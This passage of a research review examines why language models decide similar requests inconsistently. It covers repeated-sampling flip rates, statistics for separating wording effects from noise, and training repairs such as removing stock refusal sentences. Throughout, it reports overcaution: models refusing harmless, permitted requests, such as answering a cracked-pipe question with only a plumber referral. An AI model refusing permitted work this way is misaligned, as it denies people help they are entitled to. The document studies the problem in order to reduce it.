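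None of these figures comes from rewording a request. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on close variants of the same task, though the tasks are unrelated to safety. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four. The prompts in a family require the same skill, such as counting objects in a picture, but differ in names, order or layout. Each model answered every prompt six times.

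The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. Those five models averaged 85.8 percent on that measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on the 16-answer measure, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4 and 73.7 percent.

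Repeating each prompt roughly separates chance from the effect of the prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8 percent of tries. If its errors had been spread randomly, it would have answered all four tries correctly on 0.978⁴ = 91.5 percent of prompts. It did so on 97.5 percent, so it must have failed a few prompts repeatedly and answered nearly all the others reliably. Across all 18 models, consistent failures on particular prompts and variation between runs each accounted for about half of the shortfall on families.

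Failures also rarely extended to a whole family. For the 12 best models, in 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with only one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time. Small changes to a task can therefore cause stable failures even in the strongest models. But not all the changes were trivial. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that it was harder. About three quarters of all wrong answers were errors in reading images. The researchers had also kept only prompts that some earlier model had failed.

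The exam also recorded some refusals, although every task was harmless. OpenAI's and Google's models refused none. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 percent of tries, and Claude Fable 5.2 refused on 0.6 percent, or about 20 tries. Fable's refusals fell in 4 of the 136 families (2.9 percent). It made 96 tries on those four families and refused about a fifth of them. This is a small but direct example of one of the best current models deciding nearly identical harmless requests differently. Kelly and colleagues counted any block by the provider as a refusal, so a separate safety classifier may have caused the refusals.

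### The same words, sent again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often decisions change without any rewording. He gave four open models 876 harmful requests, each in a single wording, and collected 20 responses to each request, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose responses received more than one label.

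| Model | All 20 responses | Five at temperature 0 | Five at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The rates in the last column are in the same range as Gondil's 6 to 25 percent, although Gondil varied the wording and Larsen didn't. The two studies used different models and requests, so the similarity doesn't prove that wording had no effect on Gondil's results. But before attributing a mixed-decision rate of that size to wording, researchers need to compare it with the rate for repeats of the same wording.

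Even temperature 0 doesn't remove all the variation. At that setting a model should always pick the most probable word, but small rounding differences between runs can change which word that is. Llama gave five identical responses to 73 percent of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18 percent.

The judge, Claude, added some flips by labeling identical responses differently. It gave mixed labels for 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical responses, and for 1 of 643 such requests for Llama. Claude and a second judge, a larger Llama model, agreed on 89 percent of the responses that both labeled (kappa of 0.62). When Larsen kept only the responses on which they agreed, the flip rate for the two models concerned fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. That restriction may also have removed some real changes, because judges tend to disagree about borderline responses.

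The number of labels mattered about as much. With three labels, the average flip rate over all 20 responses was 24.9 percent. For the same responses, counting partial compliance as compliance reduced the rate to 17.8 percent, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4 percent, less than half the three-label rate.

Variation was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 80 percent of its responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests related to copyright, 89 percent were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Rules on reproducing text leave more room for interpretation than rules on self-harm, so this fits the view that unclear rules lead to unstable decisions. However, Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and did not examine the models' rules.

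All four models are small. This report has no comparable measurement for the strongest models, which make fewer errors, so their decisions on clear requests can flip at random less often.

### Separating wording from chance

A study can estimate the effect of wording by sending each version of a request more than once. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that a model refuses two wordings. The chance that one response to each leads to different decisions is

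*D* = *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁),

which can be rearranged as

*D* = [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The part in square brackets is the average rate at which two responses to the same wording differ. Only the last term is due to the change in wording. If a model refuses one version 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the decisions differ in 42 percent of comparisons. Two responses to the same version would differ 33 percent of the time on average, so the change in wording adds 9 points, which is the square of the 0.3 gap in refusal rates. When researchers take one response to each wording, noise mostly hides even a 30-point effect on the refusal rate.

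Judge errors can create the same illusion. If a judge mislabels each response with probability *e*, two identical decisions will appear different with probability *q* = 2*e*(1 − *e*), and the observed disagreement becomes

*D*_obs = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*D*.

If the judge mislabels 5 percent of responses, *q* is 9.5 percent, and a true disagreement of 2 percent would appear as 11 percent. The same formula applies to repeats of one wording, so subtracting their disagreement from the disagreement between wordings removes *q*. The result is the effect of wording multiplied by 1 − 2*q*, which is a slight underestimate. This works only if the judge's errors don't depend on the wording. A judge that sees the request may be swayed by the same alarming words as the model, so a careful study would check a sample of labels by hand for each wording.

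Suppose such a study finds 12 percent disagreement between wordings and 9 percent between repeats, an excess of 3 points. Correcting for a judge error rate of 5 percent gives 0.03 / 0.81 = 0.037. The square root of this value is the typical difference in refusal probability between two wordings of a request, about 19 percentage points, which can't be calculated from the flip rate alone.

The paraphrases need a separate check, because repeating the same request can't show whether a paraphrase changed its meaning. People who don't know the model's decisions should confirm that each version asks for the same thing and that the rule requires the same decision. They should check the sets after any automatic filtering, because even a filter that is 96 percent accurate leaves an error in many sets.

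Every request should also have the same number of paraphrases and responses. A model that refuses 90 percent of the time gives mixed decisions in 18 percent of pairs of responses but in 41 percent of sets of five, so rates based on different numbers aren't comparable. For the same reason, disagreement between pairs is a better main result than the share of sets with any flip. If researchers divide the results into bands or topics, they should report how many requests each contains. They should calculate uncertainty from the number of requests, since 20 responses to one request are not 20 independent tests. They should also report flips toward refusal and toward compliance separately, for both harmful and benign requests, so that a general change in willingness to refuse isn't mistaken for a change in consistency.

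## Does changing the training data make decisions more consistent?

Researchers can test an explanation of inconsistent refusals by trying to remove the supposed cause, and each of the four explanations predicts that a different repair will help. If alarming words trigger refusals because they appear alongside refusals in the training data, breaking that link should reduce refusals of harmless requests that contain those words. Xue and colleagues found roughly this when they added harmless examples matched to the harmful ones.

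| Explanation | Repair that should help | Requests that should improve most |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned surface cues | Break the link between a cue and refusal | Those that contain the cue |
| The model detects harm but doesn't act on it | Tie the decision more closely to the harm signal | Those whose harm the model already represents correctly |
| The examples leave the rule open | Add reasons or the text of the rule | Those unlike the training examples |
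| The written rule is unclear | Clarify the text and grade by the new version | Those on which readers disagree |

A drop in false refusals alone doesn't confirm any of these explanations, because the model may simply have become less likely to refuse any request. A rise in *d′*, which measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from benign requests, helps rule that out.

### Removing the refusal sentence

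In training data, responses to harmful requests usually open with a stock apology or refusal and then explain the refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim tested whether the stock opening causes false refusals. They fine-tuned each of four base models, which had no assistant training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples.

The researchers kept the harmful requests the same and varied only the responses. They moved the refusal sentence, removed it, or removed the explanation, which they call the rationale. They also compared request-specific rationales, which name the action (for instance, by stating that counterfeiting money is illegal), with generic ones, which mention only "this kind of behavior".

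The table shows the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests. The requests in OKTest and the safe part of XSTest are harmless but look harmful, and partial answers to them counted as refusals.

| Response in the safety examples | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (safe) | OKTest (safe) |
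|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal sentence in the middle | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Refusal sentence at the end | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Generic rationale | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Request-specific rationale | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Deleting the refusal sentence raised compliance with safe XSTest questions from 39 to 71 percent, and request-specific rationales raised it to 80 percent. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at most 4 points. If we average the two tests of each kind, *d′* rises from 1.80 to 2.15 and then to 2.40, so the model became better at distinguishing safe from harmful requests, not just more willing to answer. Rationales alone also raised *d′* in the Gemma and Qwen models. They lowered it slightly in Mistral, but that model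 already refused almost every harmful request, which makes its *d′* imprecise.

The rationales' extra length doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers cut each rationale to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal sentence, Llama still answered 74 percent of the safe XSTest questions.

Another experiment tied the refusal sentence to particular words. The researchers made five versions of the training data, one each for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, the roughly 51 responses to requests containing that version's word began with a refusal sentence, and the rest had only rationales. The researchers then tested every model on 50 harmless requests per word. The table shows how many of these requests Llama answered. For each word, the middle column averages the four models whose refusal sentences were tied to the other words.

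| Word in the harmless request | Refusal sentence tied to this word | Tied to another word | No refusal sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| kill | 76% | 82.5% | 82% |
| money | 36% | 42% | 60% |
| steal | 52% | 65.5% | 64% |
| shoot | 72% | 88.5% | 88% |

For each word, Llama's compliance was lowest in the version trained with the refusal sentence paired with that word. Across all four base models, this held in 18 of the 20 combinations of word and model, and that version tied for lowest in the other two. The average gap was 8 to 15 points, depending on the model. This is the clearest evidence so far that training can create a word cue, because the harmful requests were identical and only the placement of the refusal sentence differed. Training also had a broader effect, since compliance in the "money" row fell by 18 points even when the refusal sentence was paired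 with a different word.

### Credit for the cue and credit for the reasons

Kim and Kim's results support both the cue explanation and the case for teaching reasons, because deleting the refusal sentence changes two things. The first words of a response largely determine whether it is a refusal. A model trained on one stock opening therefore only needs to predict when to use it, and it can do that using any cue that separates the harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. Without that opening, the first words depend on the request. To predict that a response begins by calling counterfeiting illegal, the model has to represent what the user asked for and what is wrong with it.

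In a control, Kim and Kim kept the rationales but started each with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusal. Llama's compliance with safe XSTest questions fell from 71 to 44 percent, losing 27 of the 32 points gained by deleting the refusal sentence. The greeting also reversed most of the gain in Mistral and Gemma, but less than half in Qwen. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained this way thanked the user and recommended a plumber. A fixed opening evidently causes much of the over-refusal, even when the rationales remain.

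Adding reasons after a refusal sentence did not help when there were few safety examples. With 256 examples, Llama answered 39 percent of safe questions after training on refusals with reasons, and 48 percent after training on refusals alone. With 2,048 examples, it answered 16 percent after training on refusals alone, 35 percent with reasons added, and 70 percent with reasons only. The explanations seem to have limited the spread of refusal to safe questions as the safety data grew.

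Request-specific rationales outperformed generic ones by 14 points, which also supports teaching reasons and fits the results of model spec midtraining. This evidence isn't conclusive, because generic rationales repeat the same phrases across many requests and may act partly as another fixed template.

The effect also appeared without any training. The researchers put five example exchanges in the prompt of a base model, three of them about safety. A model declined to explain how to kill a Python process when the safety examples contained refusal sentences and reasons, but gave the command when they contained only reasons. Removing the refusal sentences raised Llama's compliance with safe XSTest questions from 52 to 81 percent. Since the weights never changed, slow learning of intent during training can't fully explain the effect. A model may also continue whatever pattern of response appears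 in its prompt.

### Harmless requests built from alarming words

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu and colleagues tried to stop small reasoning models from relying on two cues, alarming vocabulary and the template. The template is the standard wrapper of role markers and instructions around a user's message.

They first measured how much each word fragment *x*ᵢ in a harmful request contributes to the refusal. They masked it and recorded the change in the probability of the refusal the model had given:

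TSS(*x*ᵢ) = | (1/*n*) Σₜ [log π(*y*ₜ given *x* with *x*ᵢ masked) − log π(*y*ₜ given *x*)] |.

Here TSS is the token sensitivity score, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the refusal, and π is the probability the model assigns. The researchers averaged the score over three formats of the prompt. In an invented example, masking one word lowers the refusal's average log-probability from −0.2 to −1.7, so that word scores 1.5, while masking another lowers it to −0.25, so that one scores 0.05. A high score doesn't prove that a word is only a surface cue, because in a harmful request the word may express the harm.

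GPT-4o then received up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens from each request and used them to write a harmless request, for instance about defending a system instead of attacking it. Another model wrote a helpful answer. With these pairs in the training data, a model that refuses whenever those tokens appear makes errors in training.

For the template, the researchers added a consistency penalty. During fine-tuning on harmful requests, the loss was

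*L* = *L*(*y* | *X*) + 0.5 · *L*(*y* | *X′*),

where *y* is the safe response, *X* is the full input and *X′* is the same input with the template hidden from the model. Unlike the rewards described earlier, this objective covers two versions of one request, much as consistency training for safety classifiers covers paraphrases. It pairs formats, though, and not wordings. In reinforcement learning, the penalty applied only to responses that a judge had rated safe.

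The next table compares ordinary training with the repaired version. Harmful compliance is the average over three test sets, and false refusal is the average over XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject. The values of *d′* are calculated from these averages.

| Model and training | Harmful compliance | False refusal | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, fine-tuning | 9.8% → 13.9% | 48.7% → 33.7% | 1.33 → 1.51 |
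| DeepSeek distilled 7B, reinforcement learning | 0.1% → 2.9% | 74.3% → 31.0% | 2.47 → 2.39 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, fine-tuning | 4.6% → 11.4% | 45.0% → 22.7% | 1.81 → 1.96 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, reinforcement learning | 0.5% → 5.0% | 42.3% → 20.3% | 2.79 → 2.48 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning | 5.2% → 11.9% | 43.0% → 27.7% | 1.80 → 1.77 |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 0.5% → 1.7% | 34.0% → 18.7% | 3.02 → 3.01 |

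False refusals fell by 15 to 43 points, while harmful compliance rose by 1 to 7 points. For many uses, that is a good trade-off. But *d′* rose in only two of the six comparisons and fell or barely changed in the rest. On these tests, the repair seems mainly to have made the models less likely to refuse. *d′* is imprecise when rates are this close to zero, so a modest improvement in the reinforcement learning rows could go undetected.

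The repair had a much larger effect on requests that resembled its training data. The researchers took 150 harmful prompts and built a harmless partner for each from its sensitive words, as they had for the training data. The 7B model refused about 95 percent of the partners after reinforcement learning alone, but only 32.67 percent with the repair. Its refusal of the harmful prompts hardly changed, going from 98.67 to 98 percent, so *d′* rose from 0.60 to 2.50. The model clearly learned to handle the kind of contrast it was trained on, but the other tests give little sign that the skill carried over.

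Removing one part of the repair at a time gives better evidence about causes. The template gap in this table is the average number of points by which the 7B model's refusal rate on harmful requests changed without the template.

| Reinforcement learning with | False refusal | Template gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 74.3% | 6.5 points |
| Harmless examples only | 28.7% | 12.9 points |
| Consistency penalty only | 70.0% | 2.6 points |
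| Both | 31.0% | 3.6 points |

Each part mostly affected its own target, as the cue explanation predicts. Using only the harmless examples also doubled the template gap, which suggests that the model relied more on one cue when the other stopped being useful.

Adding harmless examples mattered more than using token scores to choose their words. Fine-tuning with harmless requests built around randomly chosen words from the harmful prompts cut false refusals from 48.7 to 35.3 percent, while using the highest-scoring words cut them to 28 percent. About two thirds of the reduction didn't depend on finding the most influential words, although using those words also preserved more refusals of harmful requests. The ordinary training appears to have contained no harmless requests, so adding almost any might have helped.

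### Three phases in the training curves

Liu and colleagues also describe three phases in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the reward, false refusals and the template gap all rose, which they interpret as the model learning to refuse whenever it sees the template. From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed while false refusals kept rising, and they infer that the model began to rely on alarming words instead of the template. After that, the reward leveled off near its maximum and the training signal shrank. They compare this to gradient starvation, in which an easy feature stops a network from learning a harder one.

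The phases are the paper's interpretation of the curves, which don't track sensitivity to words step by step. A model that refused a growing share of all requests would produce the same second phase. Once it refuses nearly every request with or without the template, the gap between the two refusal rates has to close, whichever cue the model uses.

The shrinking signal has a simple source in their training method. For each prompt the model writes four responses, and each response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ has the advantage

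*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable. If all four refuse a harmful prompt and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing through the reward. That holds for a model that refused because of a word and equally for one that understood the request, so the flat reward doesn't reveal which rule the model has learned.

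### Repairs to the link between detection and refusal

If models detect harm but fail to act on it, a repair should target what happens after detection. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 2 using harmful requests and harmless ones that models tend to refuse. In two-dimensional plots of the model's activations, the two groups were distinguishable at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. They also found that the training updates from harmful prompts were very similar to one another, and were closer to updates that would teach the model to refuse the harmless prompts than to updates that would teach it to answer them.

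The GOAL method changes training in two ways. First, when the model trains on a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, GOAL removes the part of the update that lies along the few directions that dominate the harmful updates. If *g* is the original update and *P* is the projection onto those directions, training uses *g* − *Pg*. Second, GOAL adds a term to the loss that pushes the harmless lookalikes and the harmful requests apart at the final layer. Compared with the next-best method, GOAL improved false refusals by up to 14 percent and safety by up to 1.2 percent.

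This fits the idea that the model represents the distinction but loses it before reaching a decision. The support is limited because two groups can overlap in a two-dimensional plot and still be separable in the thousands of dimensions the model uses. The training data also included correctly answered lookalikes, which might help even if the cue explanation is right.

Changing training responses can also change how readily a model refuses without making it more selective. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMo2 7B in which researchers identified the training examples that most influenced refusal and rewrote their responses. Rewriting them toward refusal made the model safer on several benchmarks but also increased false refusals.

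### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

In the experiments so far, models were trained to either refuse or answer. OpenAI's safe-completion training, used for GPT-5, gives the model three options: a full answer, general help without the dangerous details, or a refusal that offers alternatives. Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two models that resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each.

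Safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and left safety about the same on other prompts. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts. It rose by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious prompts, because the model offered safe alternatives when the comparison model only refused.

People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

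| Comparison | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training, safe completion | 87%, 90% | 30%, 53% |
| Released models: o3, GPT-5 Thinking | 85%, 90% | 32%, 56% |

The first pair is the better test because the second differs in much besides safety training. Even in the first pair, the new method changed the response options, the reward and apparently the policy. The old policy on illicit behavior was based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and the new one is based on whether the response would materially help someone do harm. The gain could come from the clearer criterion, as the unclear-rule explanation predicts, or from giving the model an option between refusing and complying.

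Inconsistent decisions could matter less if models had an option between complying and refusing. When a model must do one or the other, a slight change in wording near the boundary can switch its response from full instructions to a refusal. If the model can also give general information, the same change may alter only the level of detail. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were less severe than o3's, with 14.7 percent posing moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent for o3.

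Wording still matters under the new policy, by design. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information it could otherwise give. o3 decided two requests for the same information differently. Yuan and colleagues show GPT-5's response to only one of them, and they don't report how often GPT-5 treats both requests in such a pair alike.

### Fewer errors can mean less agreement

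None of these studies measured, before and after the repair, how often rewording a request changes the model's decision. The template gap comes closest, but it is a difference between two averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Error rates are a poor measure of consistency. If a model refuses a share *p* of harmless requests, two of them picked at random receive different decisions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For the 7B model on the 150 harmless partners, *p* fell from 0.947 to 0.327 after the repair, so this probability rose from 10 to 44 percent. The repaired model was right far more often but less consistent across harmless requests, because the original had refused nearly all of them. For Kim and Kim's Llama model, the same probability on safe XSTest questions fell from 48 to 32 percent with request-specific rationales. Neither figure measures how often a model decides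 differently on two wordings of the same request.

Most of the detailed evidence also comes from small open models that researchers trained themselves. Removing the refusal sentence still raised compliance with safe XSTest questions in larger models, from 50 to 75 percent in Llama with 70 billion parameters and from 42 to 79 percent in Qwen with 72 billion. But Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 85 percent of those questions and 82 percent of OKTest, more than any version in the experiment, and its harmful compliance was 7 and 4 percent. Developers had evidently found other ways to reduce false refusals by 2024, but their training data aren't public.

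Many false refusals remained after every fix. Llama still refused a fifth of the safe XSTest questions after training on request-specific rationales. The models in *DeShortcut-Align* refused 41 to 47 percent of the FalseReject requests, even where their refusals on XSTest had fallen to 7 percent. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) concludes that existing methods only partly solve the problem. Its approach rewards a model's reasoning and its final answer differently, so that the model can consider a risky interpretation of a request before giving a safe response.
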